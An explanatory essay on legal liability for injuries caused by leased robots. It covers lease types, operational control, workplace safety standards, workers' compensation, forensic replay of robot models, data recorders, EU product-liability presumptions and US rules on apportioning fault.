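Aviation lawyers call a lease without a crew a dry lease and a lease with at least one crew member a wet lease. A dry lease corresponds to a bare hire, and a wet lease to an operated hire. Operational control means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. The lessee normally has it under a dry lease, and the lessor normally has it under a wet lease.

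eCFR's *Truth-in-leasing clause requirement in leases and conditional sales contracts* applies to aircraft of more than 12,500 pounds, with exceptions for many leases that involve licensed airlines. The lease must end with a clause in large print, just above the signatures. It names the person responsible for operational control, who signs it and certifies that they understand their duties. It also identifies the rules under which the aircraft was maintained and inspected over the previous 12 months. The lessee must post a copy to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours, keep another in the aircraft and normally give 48 hours' notice of the first flight.

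Even a signed clause isn't conclusive about who controls the equipment. FAA's *Truth in Leasing* (2016) describes "sham" dry leases, in which the leasing company services and flies the aircraft itself. To find out who is really in control, the regulator looks at who accepts flight requests, whom the pilots work for, who maintains the aircraft, who checks it before departure and who pays for the fuel. FAA (2020) similarly tells inspectors that a lease explicitly giving one party operational control may not settle the matter.

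A robot owner and a client could go through a similar list. For a hospital that subscribes to a robot and runs it with its own staff, the answers might be:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which tasks does the robot do, and when? | Hospital |
| How fast may it move, within the maker's maximum? | Hospital |
| Who can take over its movements remotely? | Owner |
| When does its software change? | Owner or model developer |
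| Which earlier training stays in its weights? | Owner |
| Who can stop it at once? | Hospital staff on the spot, and perhaps the owner remotely |

The aviation rule names a single responsible person, which would be misleading here. A truth-in-leasing clause for a robot would have to name someone for each kind of control. It should also describe the robot's recent history, as the aviation clause does for an aircraft. Hospital B would then have signed a page stating that the robot had last worked in a warehouse and still had the warehouse's training.

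No law requires such a clause for robots. An owner could add one at almost no cost, although some may prefer not to put a client's training in writing.

### Remote workers, updates and the model

Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026) reports that most humanoids are still remotely operated. If the owner's employee steers the robot through the hospital from an office, the employee is in much the same position as the crane driver. The hospital decides what the robot should carry, and the employee decides how to steer the robot. The owner would normally be liable for the employee's carelessness.

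A remote worker sees only what the cameras show, so hospital staff may have to report whether the corridor is clear. If a nurse wrongly says it is, the hospital may be liable for the mistake. Commands also take time to arrive. With a half-second delay, a crate moving at two metres a second travels a metre before the robot receives an order to stop. If the crate hits a visitor within that metre, even an attentive worker could not have prevented the accident, so the visitor would have a better claim against whoever decided to run the robot at that speed over that connection.

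The remote worker may also work for a subcontractor, perhaps in another country. Burger suggests that the owner would then be vicariously liable only if it closely directed the worker. Otherwise, the visitor might have to show that the owner carelessly chose the subcontractor or designed the arrangement.

An automatic update involves no operator. Vicarious liability requires a person who did something wrong, so the visitor would look for a mistake by the people who wrote, tested or released the update. Their employer would be liable for that mistake. The hospital has no control over an update it can neither see nor refuse, but it might be negligent itself if it received a warning and kept the robot running near visitors.

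When the model directs the robot, as in the warehouse and hospital example, the lent-worker rule does not strictly apply, because a model is not an employee and the law does not treat it as capable of negligence. The question from the crane case is still useful by analogy. The hospital told the robot to carry a crate, but the weights determined how it moved. The owner had decided what training stayed in those weights, so on this view the owner controlled the robot's movement, which was the dangerous part.

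The owner's best reply is that the hospital also had some control over how the robot moved, because it could have set a lower speed limit. Under the crane test, a right to control counts equally whether or not it is used. Control therefore looks shared, as it was in Viasystems. But the owner knew about the crate training and the hospital did not, so a court comparing their fault would probably treat the hospital's failure to lower the limit as less serious than the owner's fault.

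### Three accidents at Chinese events

In the Linyi, Hangzhou and Xiangyang accidents, several businesses shared control of the robot or the site. Legal Daily and 胡 report who ran each robot and how each case ended:

| Accident | Who ran the robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boy struck at a shopping centre, Linyi, March 2026 | The rental company | The company paid his medical bills and a nutrition allowance |
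| Fall on a red carpet at a restaurant opening, Hangzhou, December 2025 | The rental company | A private settlement in which both sides bore part of the loss |
| Girl kicked at a science museum, Xiangyang, November 2025 | Staff at the museum, where a separate company ran the exhibits | A settlement in 2026, on confidential terms |

None of these cases led to a reported judgment. The Civil Code's general rules on injuries are settled, but the lawyers who applied them to robots were giving opinions.

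The main rule for an operated hire is Article 1191 of the code, which makes an employer liable for harm its staff cause while doing their work. The employer can recover the money from a worker who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Zhang Li, the law professor who described such a hire as more than a lease, told Legal Daily that the owner should therefore bear most of the responsibility if its operator makes a mistake. Many people in the rental trade assume the same.

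Article 1191 also makes a business liable for the agency workers it uses, while the employment agency is liable only for its own fault. This is nearly the reverse of the English starting point. A shop that rents a robot with an operator is buying a service, so the ordinary employer rule fits better. A hospital that used an agency worker to run a robot it had leased would more likely come under the agency rule.

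Event organisers and managers of public places have a separate duty to keep people safe. Zhang said the organiser would usually bear most of the responsibility for a slippery or uneven floor or a missing barrier. In the Xiangyang case, the lawyer Luo Sikai told Hu that the museum had to make sure its equipment ran safely, remove hidden dangers and put up warnings.

According to Luo, if an employee of the company running the exhibits was at the controls, the company would be directly liable and the museum would have only "supplementary" liability. For example, if the child's loss were 100,000 yuan and the company could pay only 60,000, the museum might have to pay some or all of the remaining 40,000, depending on its own fault. It could try to recover that money from the company later.

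The maker is liable if a defect in design or manufacture caused the accident. Zhang added that a maker may also be responsible if it gave too little warning about the limits on a robot's use. In Hangzhou, a clear warning about soft floor coverings might have prevented the fall. In Linyi, the robot's failure to stop promptly could be due to a design defect or to a late command from the operator.

Several of these causes often combine. Xu Ying, a lawyer in Beijing, gave Legal Daily the example of an unstable robot, a rental company that skipped the site test and an organiser that failed to keep the audience back. A court would divide responsibility according to each party's fault and contribution. If it could not work out the shares, it might divide the loss equally, or make each party liable for the whole loss and leave them to divide it among themselves afterwards.

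The Hangzhou settlement seems reasonable under that approach. The lessor had asked for level ground and the organiser provided a carpet, but the operator could see the carpet before starting the show.

The Linyi case is harder. The boy crossed the cordon despite repeated warnings, which could reduce his compensation. But a former rental worker told Hu that most spectators at these shows are now children, so it was easy to foresee that someone would cross the line. Zhou Di, a senior engineer, said robots cannot reliably detect running children in a crowd because people block their sensors. He called for solid barriers around any routine with kicks or swinging arms. He also said many shows do not reduce the force or range of the robot's movements, because organisers want a more impressive performance.

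### Why a new site needs a new assessment

In a bare hire, the client's own employees run the robot, so the client usually answers for their carelessness. The client also controls the building. That leaves open whether anyone has checked that this robot is suitable for this work at this site.

For industrial robots, the main international standard is ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and is mainly for makers. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the load, the layout and the people nearby, and is mainly for the integrator, the business that puts these together and takes charge of the safety plan. The integrator's work goes roughly as follows:

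1. Define the tasks, the space, the people who may come near and the mistakes they can be expected to make.
2. Identify the hazards in each task, including cleaning and repairs, and estimate how likely and how serious an injury would be.
3. Reduce the risks by changing the design first, for example with a lighter load. Then add guards and protective functions, and use warnings and training for what remains.
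4. Test that the protections work in the finished installation.
5. Tell the user what risks remain and how to keep them under control.

The 2025 edition treats safe collaboration with people as a property of the application. A robot that works safely beside people with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife or a heavy crate. An assessment for one site therefore doesn't carry over to the next, even if the robot's files are identical.

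One of the standard's protective methods, which keeps a moving robot at a distance from people, shows why. Leaving out allowances for measurement errors, the minimum distance is

S = v_person × (t_react + t_stop) + v_robot × t_react + d_stop

where t_react is the time the system takes to notice a person and begin to stop, t_stop is the time the robot then needs to stop, and d_stop is how far it moves while stopping. Designers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows down by four metres a second every second.

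| Speed of the crate | Stopping time | Distance moved while stopping | Minimum distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 m | About 2 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.125 s | 0.03 m | About 0.65 m |

The warehouse could use a fence to keep its staff two metres from the robot. In a hospital corridor two and a half metres wide, nobody could walk past a robot moving at that speed without coming too close, though they probably could at the lower speed. An assessor who did this calculation for the corridor would have found the problem without knowing about the robot's earlier training, if someone had measured its actual speed.

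A client that chooses the tasks, tools and layout may be the integrator, even if it doesn't know the term. Standard Bots' lease assigns much of this work to the client. A hospital could hire a specialist to do the work, but it would still have to tell the specialist when it changed the robot's tasks.

ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, although courts and regulators often use such standards as evidence of what a careful business would do. It excludes healthcare uses and service robots in places open to the public, so it would cover the robot in the warehouse but probably not in the hospital corridor. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but it was not written for a humanoid that carries crates. The ISO 10218 method of assessment would still be useful in the hospital, even where the standard does not formally apply.

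### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An ordinary robot arm is bolted down, so cutting its power is usually the safest way to stop it. A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so if someone cuts the power, it may fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit the floor at least that far from its feet, and further if it is holding a crate.

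A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to deal with this for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards often take about three years to develop, so companies leasing humanoids have had to decide for themselves how to stop the robots safely. They could have the robot crouch before it switches off, or keep people out of the area where it could fall. Both options depend on the site, because a robot has no room to crouch on a staircase and a hospital can't keep a corridor clear all day.

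The new standard will cover industrial robots, so it may not settle what is safe in a hospital or at a show.

### Several employers in one building

A hospital's own nurses may share a corridor with a contractor's cleaners and an operator from the robot's owner. American workplace safety law can hold more than one of their employers responsible for the same hazard. Under a 1999 directive, OSHA's inspectors consider four roles:

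- A creating employer caused the hazard. This could be the owner, if it sent a robot that moved too fast.
- An exposing employer has staff who face the hazard. This would include both the hospital and the cleaning company.
- A correcting employer has the job of fixing the hazard, such as a company with a contract to maintain the robot's sensors.
- A controlling employer has general authority over the site and can require others to correct hazards. This would normally be the hospital.

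One business can have several roles. The cleaning company could not repair the robot, but it would be expected to warn its staff, ask the hospital to act and, if the danger was serious enough, move the staff out of the corridor.

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors often have to rely on the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect their own staff from serious recognised hazards. Under the directive, inspectors can cite an employer for breaking that clause only if its own staff were exposed to the hazard. To cite the robot's owner for creating the hazard, they would need to show that it broke a more specific rule, such as the general standard on machine guards. The hospital could therefore be penalised for a hazard the owner created, while the owner avoided a penalty.

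OSHA would have even more difficulty citing Warehouse A. The directive covers employers whose conduct affects a shared worksite, and OSHA must normally issue a citation within six months of a violation, but the accident happened a year into the hospital's lease. These rules also protect employees, so they would not directly help an injured visitor.

### When the injured person works for the client

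If the crate had hit a nurse, the hospital's legal position would have been different. In the United States, workers' compensation pays for an injured employee's medical treatment and part of their lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the employee usually cannot sue the employer, even for negligence. Workers' compensation generally pays nothing for pain and suffering, so the employee has a strong reason to look for someone else to sue.

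Suppose the nurse's full loss is $200,000 and workers' compensation pays $70,000. The nurse can still sue the robot's owner and maker, and perhaps the model developer. Workers' compensation law doesn't protect Warehouse A either, because Warehouse A never employed the nurse. If the nurse recovers the full $200,000 from the owner, the hospital's compensation insurer can usually claim back its $70,000. The nurse then keeps $130,000 of the award, for a total of $200,000 before legal fees.

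Now suppose the hospital was 40% responsible. If a visitor had been hurt, the owner could normally have asked the hospital to contribute $80,000. But when a nurse is hurt, many states bar that claim because the hospital has already paid through workers' compensation. The owner may then have to pay the whole $200,000. In states where a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the owner might owe $120,000, and the nurse would lose part of the damages. Illinois allows the claim against the employer but generally limits it to what the employer owes in workers' compensation, here $70,000.

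An indemnity can shift the cost back to the hospital. Most states let an employer agree by contract to cover another company's losses, even if the injured person is the employer's own worker. New York, for example, allows such a claim under a written agreement made before the accident, and otherwise only if the injury is "grave". The client's indemnity in a robot lease is therefore worth most to the owner when the robot injures one of the client's workers, which is probably the most common kind of accident in a warehouse.

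The employer's protection has exceptions, mostly for deliberate harm. Ohio presumes that an employer meant to injure a worker if it deliberately removed a safety guard. A lawyer could argue that switching off a robot's speed limit is equivalent, but a software setting is quite different from the physical guards that Ohio's courts have had in mind.

The lent-worker test can also decide whether an injured employee may sue. If the owner's operator carelessly drives the robot into a nurse, the nurse can normally sue the owner. Workers' compensation usually bars claims against colleagues as well as employers, so the owner might argue that the operator was under the hospital's control and had temporarily become the nurse's colleague. If the robot hurts the operator instead, the operator can claim compensation from the owner and sue the hospital for negligence, unless the hospital can show that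 it was the operator's temporary employer.

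## Tracing an injury to the party whose act or omission caused it

Knowing who controlled the robot and the corridor doesn't explain why the crate moved so fast. The robot may already have moved that way with the maker's original model, or the warehouse may have taught it to. The owner may have botched a reset, or the hospital may have set too high a speed limit. A worn joint may have overshot. Glare from a window may have hidden the visitor from the cameras. These causes would all look much the same to a witness in the corridor.

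The visitor usually has to prove both what physically caused the movement and which business acted wrongly or failed to act. After a failed reset, these are separate questions. The robot moves the crate because of the warehouse's training, and the reset matters only because it would have removed that training. An engineer can run experiments to show that the training caused the movement, but only contracts and service records can show who was supposed to remove it.

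### Replaying the accident

In a replay, an engineer takes the camera images, joint positions and instruction recorded just before the accident, feeds them into a copy of the model and notes which movement it chooses. The engineer then changes one thing and runs it again. Some causes need a different comparison:

| Suspected cause | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The recorded inputs on the maker's original weights and on the weights in use | Both swing the crate fast |
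| An earlier client's training | Weights saved before and after that client's lease | Only the later weights swing it fast |
| The owner's failed reset | Hashes of the files in use and of the files the owner was supposed to restore | The hashes differ |
| A current setting | The same model output under the old and new controller limits | The crate moves dangerously fast only under the new limit |
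| Worn hardware | The joint positions the software commanded and those the sensors measured | The command was safe, but the arm did not follow it |
| The site | The same robot and files, with and without the suspected condition | The fault disappears when, say, someone covers the window |

The tests for hardware and site need the actual robot, so nobody should repair it before an engineer has measured it.

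If many clients have trained the robot, the engineer can replay the accident on the versions saved after each round. Twelve rounds of training leave 13 versions, counting the original. The engineer first tests a version near the middle. If it swings the crate fast, the habit began in that version or an earlier one. Otherwise, it began later. Repeating this on the remaining versions finds where the habit began in about four tests, provided it never disappeared and came back. Testing all 13 would be safer, because later training can suppress a habit.

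A replay can also find more than one cause. Suppose the original model moves the crate at 0.6 metres a second, which is slow enough to be safe, and the retrained model moves it at 2 metres a second. A controller limit of 0.5 metres a second would have made either model safe. The accident would not have happened without both the warehouse's training and the missing limit, so lawyers would call each a "but-for" cause. The replay cannot divide the blame between them, but a court would do so by considering what each business knew and could reasonably have done.

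### Random movements and missing files

Many robot models generate movements partly at random. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement, so the same images can produce different movements. An engineer who doesn't have the original random numbers has to run the replay many times and compare rates.

Let p₀ be the share of runs with a dangerous swing on the original weights, and p₁ the share on the retrained weights. If the training only ever added dangerous swings and never prevented any, the chance that it caused a particular one is

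(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The result is 95% with rates of 2% and 40%, but only 33% with rates of 20% and 30%, even though the training clearly made the robot worse. American civil courts generally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. Here, that would require the training to have more than doubled the rate. Some courts have used the same threshold for statistics about drugs and chemicals.

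Once the replayed model chooses a different movement from the one recorded, the recorded images no longer match what the robot's cameras would have seen. The engineer then needs a simulation or a physical re-enactment, and both add assumptions. A replay on a fast laboratory computer may also miss a fault caused by a command reaching the robot late.

The developer may have replaced a model on a remote server after the accident. If it kept only the old model's hash, an engineer could check whether a file matched that model but could not recreate the model from the hash. The owner therefore needs a contract that requires the developer to archive each version. Without recorded inputs, even a complete archive shows only how the models behave in general.

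### The Holbrook case

Tracing a cause can take years even when the robots follow fixed programs. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. Her husband sued five companies in March 2017. According to Courthouse News, he described three of them in the complaint as makers of the robots and the other two as having helped with installation.

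In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the federal judge Jarbou set out the most likely course of events. The assembly line had six zones, separated by retractable walls. Opening a zone's door shut down only that zone. A robot had become stuck across a lowered wall while reaching for a misaligned part. For reasons nobody knows, Holbrook climbed over the wall into the next zone instead of using that zone's door, so the zone stayed powered. The zone's sensors, which could react if a part shifted by four millimetres, apparently registered the fixture as empty. A robot from a third zone then brought in another part and crushed her head.

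State inspectors said a lockout device could have stopped the robot that killed a worker, and regulators proposed fining her employer $7,000, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. The employer was not a defendant in the lawsuit, probably because of workers' compensation law.

Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) recounts that an engineer from one defendant, a robot maker, visited the site and found none of the company's machines near where Holbrook died. The judge dismissed that company in 2019, before formal discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Two companies in the FANUC group left the case by agreement in June 2021. That September, Jarbou dismissed Flex-N-Gate, which had commissioned the line, because the claim concerned a product's design and both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate had neither made nor sold the product.

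Prodomax, which had designed and built the line, was the only remaining defendant. It argued that it could not have foreseen Holbrook's misuse. Jarbou rejected this because the company had installed the walls partly to stop people from moving between zones in that way. In one zone, the lowered wall stood just 37 inches above a platform. By then, four and a half years of litigation had narrowed the list of defendants but produced no verdict on the cause. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* lists no later ruling.

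Ford later won a case under the same Michigan law on misuse because a driver's failure to put the vehicle in park caused the deaths, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Syron v. Ford Motor Co* (2025).

A robot maker in Holbrook could clear itself by showing where its machines stood, but that defense isn't available to a model developer whose model was running in the robot that hurt someone. The nearest equivalent would be to replay the incident and show that the original weights handle the crate safely.

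Within hours of Holbrook's death, the line had a new program that shut down all the relevant zones when anyone opened a door. Lawyers could still compare the two programs, because an engineer can read the old rule. If the owner of a trained robot responded to an accident by retraining it and overwriting the old weights, the main evidence would be lost, so the owner should copy every file before retraining.

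Jarbou also held that the programming was part of the line's design, even though engineers finished the programming at the factory after the line was installed. A claimant could try to extend this reasoning to training a robot at a client's site. But she was applying a broad Michigan statute, and Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warns that her treatment of software as a product may be an outlier.

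### When one company holds the records

On 7 July 2016, a security robot hit a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. Its maker, Knightscope, rents its robots to clients instead of selling them. The boy's parents said the robot knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said in its incident report that the robot had veered to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into it. It also said that the sensors had registered no vibration alert and the motors had not reported an obstacle.

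Those readings fit a light collision, but they also fit a sensor too insensitive to detect a small child. Outsiders would have needed the raw data and a test of the sensor to tell the difference, but Knightscope published only its own account.

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 left much fuller records. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data for Cruise, found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. In its recall report to the federal road safety agency, Cruise said that updated software would have kept the car stationary. A robot replay would involve the same kind of comparison, but in this case the company responsible for the car made it.

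Regulators did not immediately learn everything the records showed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

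Cruise ran the cars, controlled their software and held the data, so investigators at least knew whom to ask. Evidence about a leased robot may be split between the owner, who has the service history, the hospital, which has the corridor video, and the model developer, which has the server logs. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the logistics company GXO gets Digit together with Agility's software for managing the fleet, so Agility would probably hold much of the evidence after an accident there.

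Ordinary industrial robots raise the same problem. In a complaint described by Manufacturing Dive, a worker named Hinterdobler alleges that a FANUC robot's arm released suddenly and threw him to the floor while an engineer was removing a motor. He believes Tesla has video of the incident and says the company has not let him see it, despite several requests.

### What a recorder needs to keep

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state so that investigators could find out why the robot acted as it did. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for recorders in social robots. The engineering body IEEE had meanwhile written IEEE 7001, a standard that sets levels of transparency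 for several groups, including accident investigators.

Cars are further ahead. A Chinese national standard for data recorders in automated cars took effect in January 2026. These proposals and standards mainly concern what a machine did around the time of an accident. A robot that moves between clients also needs a history of its training. Its recorder would have to keep:

- a hash of every model, adapter, scaling file and limit, with the date of each change and the name of whoever made it;
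- the camera images, joint positions, instructions and stored memory that the model received, and any random numbers it used;
- the movement the model chose, the command after the controller had applied its limits, and the movement the joints actually made;
- the time of each message to and from a server, and each use of remote control or the stop button;
- the dates of each lease, the reset the owner carried out and the results of the handover test.

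Recording the movement at three points helps to show, without a replay, whether the fault lies in the model, the settings or the hardware. If the model's output was two metres a second, the controller reduced it to 0.5 and the arm still moved at two, the fault is probably in the motor or the joint.

Most of this data takes little storage space. Suppose a robot has 30 joints and stores the commanded and measured position of each one 100 times a second, at four bytes per number. Over a year of eight-hour days, that comes to about 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Three cameras at five megabits a second each would produce about 20 terabytes. So an owner could keep the joint data and version history for years but overwrite the video after a few days, unless there has been an incident.

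The recorder then needs a reliable way to detect an incident. In the Knightscope case, a recorder that saved video only after a vibration alert would have saved nothing. Staff should be able to preserve the recording manually, and a visitor's complaint should be reason enough to do so.

European record-keeping rules are too narrow to reliably trace an injury to the party that caused it. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to allow a log of interventions and safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. If self-evolving software performs a safety function, the machine must also allow its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for one year. These records serve only to show an authority that the machine complies with the rules. In the example, a one-year record would no longer cover the warehouse's term by the time of the accident. The version log would still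 cover that term, but it probably wouldn't include a model that only moves crates, because such a model isn't likely to count as safety software.

### Keeping evidence without exposing clients

A recorder that could explain the accident would also film hospital patients and reveal the warehouse's layout and working methods. Owners are supposed to erase such material between clients. EU data protection law also requires businesses to keep personal data no longer than they need it. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but this exception hardly justifies keeping a year of corridor video in case somebody sues.

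Blurring the patients' faces would protect them but could spoil a replay, because the model would receive different images from those it received in the corridor. The recorder could instead encrypt each video, which would preserve the original images, and split the key between the client and an independent custodian so that the owner could not watch it alone. The permanent log would contain the video's hash, which would later prove that nobody had edited it.

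Training recordings are harder to handle because a warehouse may not want any copy kept after its lease ends. Even without the recordings, the saved weights can show that the habit arose during that lease. The next client needs only a short note of what the robot learned, which need not reveal the warehouse's floor plan.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Under Article 9 of the European Union's product liability directive, an injured person who has shown that a claim is plausible can get a court order for relevant evidence the defendant holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. A maker might therefore have to explain its version history instead of handing over a file of several billion numbers.

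The article covers only the parties to the case. If the visitor sued only the maker and the owner, the article would not cover the warehouse's recordings or the model developer's archive. The visitor would have to sue those companies too or rely on national rules about getting evidence from non-parties.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But under Article 10, the court presumes that the robot was defective if:

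- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the robot was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

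The crate accident may not count as an obvious malfunction. The directive's recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, whereas this robot moved as the warehouse had trained it to. The rule on excessive difficulty fits better, because the visitor could show that the robot swung the crate at two metres a second in a corridor and that an expert could not determine from the surviving files why it did so.

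Article 9 has a gap that could reward poor record-keeping. An owner that never installed a recorder can argue that it has not failed to disclose evidence because it has none, whereas a competitor that kept full logs and refused to hand them over would face a presumption of defect. The rule on excessive difficulty partly closes this gap, because missing logs make the claim harder to prove, but the visitor must still show that a defect is likely. No court has yet ruled on missing logs under the new rules.

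None of these presumptions identifies the business that trained the robot or failed to reset it. They could help the visitor win against the maker but leave the maker unable to prove the warehouse's part in the accident. A replay on the original weights would then be very useful to the maker.

The visitor has three years to sue, starting when the visitor knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the identity of the business that can be liable. If the visitor first learned of the warehouse's role two years after the accident, the three years for suing the warehouse might start only then, long after most of the robot's recordings were gone.

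### Several possible wrongdoers in American courts

American claimants get no general presumption of this kind, but they have broader access to evidence. In discovery, the visitor could demand files from the owner and the hospital and subpoena the warehouse. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. The duty to preserve records usually begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, so an owner that wiped a returned robot before anyone was hurt would normally face no penalty.

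An injured person must prove that a party's carelessness caused the injury. In a case recorded by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a jury found that the company Landstar had been negligent but that its negligence was not a factual cause of the injuries. The robot's owner could similarly admit skipping the handover test but argue that the test would have found nothing.

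Courts can leave that argument to a jury. State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Clifford Proctor v. Forrest Aggregate, LLC* (2015) describes a company that had heard a machine's brakes were bad. The appeals court found a real dispute about whether an inspection would have prevented the accident. In the robot's case, an engineer could run the missed test on the saved files to see whether it reveals the fast swing.

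The visitor may also need to show that the defendant had some warning. A claim over an alleged door malfunction failed because nothing showed that the defendant was on notice of it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Reikowsky v. Covenant Med. Ctr., Inc* (2020). A training log would be strong evidence that the robot's owner knew.

Sometimes nobody can tell which of several defendants caused the harm. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove the pellet wasn't his. The rule depends on both defendants having been careless, so it may not help someone suing a warehouse that trained its robot sensibly for its own closed site.

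The facts of Anderson v. Somberg (1975) are closer to the situation of a leased robot. The tip of a surgical instrument broke off in a patient's spine. Surgeons had already used the instrument about 20 times, and any of them might have weakened it, but the patient sued only the surgeon who operated on him, the hospital, the distributor and the manufacturer. The Supreme Court of New Jersey made these defendants prove they were not responsible and held that the jury had to find at least one of them liable. Courts elsewhere have rarely gone so far.

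If several businesses did contribute, state law determines how much each must pay. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole amount from any of them. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Some states, including Texas, generally make a defendant answer for the whole loss only if it bears more than half the fault. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the $200,000 loss to the owner, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the warehouse, which is bankrupt:

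| Rule | Available from the owner alone | Available from the hospital alone | Total the visitor can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Several only | $120,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint only above 50% fault | $200,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |

Under several liability, how the jury interprets the technical evidence affects how much the visitor can collect. If the owner persuaded the jury to move another 20 percentage points of fault to the bankrupt warehouse, the visitor would lose another $40,000. In an asbestos case summarised by LexisNexis, the only defendant at trial bore 15% of the fault and owed $2.7 million of an $18 million award.

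Juries may also put most of the blame on the person at the controls. Shook (2026), the law firm that defended Daimler Truck, reports a case in which a truck without a pedestrian detection system killed a pedestrian. The jury assigned 85% of the fault to the driver and his employer, 15% to the pedestrian and none to the manufacturer. When a robot's own model chooses the movement, a jury has no driver to assign that share to.

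Settlements complicate the division further. Casady (2023) reports an $8.4 million award over a man's death in forestry equipment. The jury assigned 10% of the fault to the seller, making its share $840,000. The seller's lawyer said the company would owe nothing after credit for what other defendants had already paid the family.

A company that settles early may still face claims from other defendants. After a helicopter crash, the engine maker Continental settled, and two other manufacturers sought reimbursement from it for its share of the damages in case they lost. Continental argued that its settlement and Delaware law protected it, but the federal judge Bibas (2021) refused to dismiss their claims. If hospital B settled with the visitor, it should still preserve the robot's files and the hospital's corridor video, because the robot's owner might later demand a contribution.

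## Proposed ways to divide the cost, and what insurers cover

A court needs an engineer's help, records from several companies and possibly years to divide the visitor's $200,000 loss by fault. Lawmakers could shorten the dispute by deciding in advance who pays: the current client, the owner, whoever changed the robot, or, when nobody was careless, the maker. No country seems to have adopted any of these rules specifically for leased robots, so claims about how businesses would respond are predictions.

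### The client in control

If the current client always paid, the visitor would know at once whom to sue. The hospital chose the task, the route and the time of day, and it could have set a lower speed limit. It benefits from the robot's work and probably has liability insurance for the building already. It is also the only business that controls how often the robot works near people, and having to pay for every accident might lead it to move its crates at night, when fewer people are around.

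But the hospital would be paying for a habit it had no practical way to detect. The published leases leave it little room to protect itself by demanding a reset or paying less for a robot with an unknown history, and under a twelve-month cap it could recover at most $36,000 from the owner. The owner could remove the training by reloading a file, but would have much less reason to do so. An event company with few assets might also be unable to pay the visitor at all.

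### The owner first, then the others

Under an owner-first rule, the owner would pay the visitor in full and then recover the money from any client, maker or developer that was at fault. The owner has a contract with every client and can examine the files between leases. The rule goes further than American lessors' existing liability, because the owner would also have to pay up front for a client's mistakes.

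Britain uses a similar sequence for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays anyone injured while the car was driving itself, then claims from whoever was responsible. If the accident happened because an insured person altered the software against the policy's terms, the insurer still has to pay an injured outsider, but it can recover the money from the person who altered the software, as far as the policy allows.

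Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how a car drives itself. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. One suggestion is to adapt this to robots by requiring a named company to vouch for how each robot moves. For a car, that company would usually be the maker or the software developer. For a leased robot, the maker could no longer vouch for the movements once the warehouse had retrained the model. Either the maker would have to approve the training, or the owner would have to take over the role and acquire the expertise to fill it. The visitor would still need a separate rule on compensation, because the British entity answers mainly to a regulator.

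The owner can recover its loss from a client only if it can prove the client was responsible and the client can pay. If a hospital supervisor bypassed the robot's speed limit, but the logs were missing or the hospital was bankrupt, the owner would bear the whole loss. Lawmakers would probably have to make insurance compulsory for owners, as Britain does for cars.

### Whoever changed the robot

Charging whoever made the change ties liability most closely to the physical cause. The robot learned to swing crates fast from the warehouse's recordings, and the warehouse could have added some in which the robot slowed down for a passer-by. EU law already partly takes this approach by treating some parties that modify a product as manufacturers.

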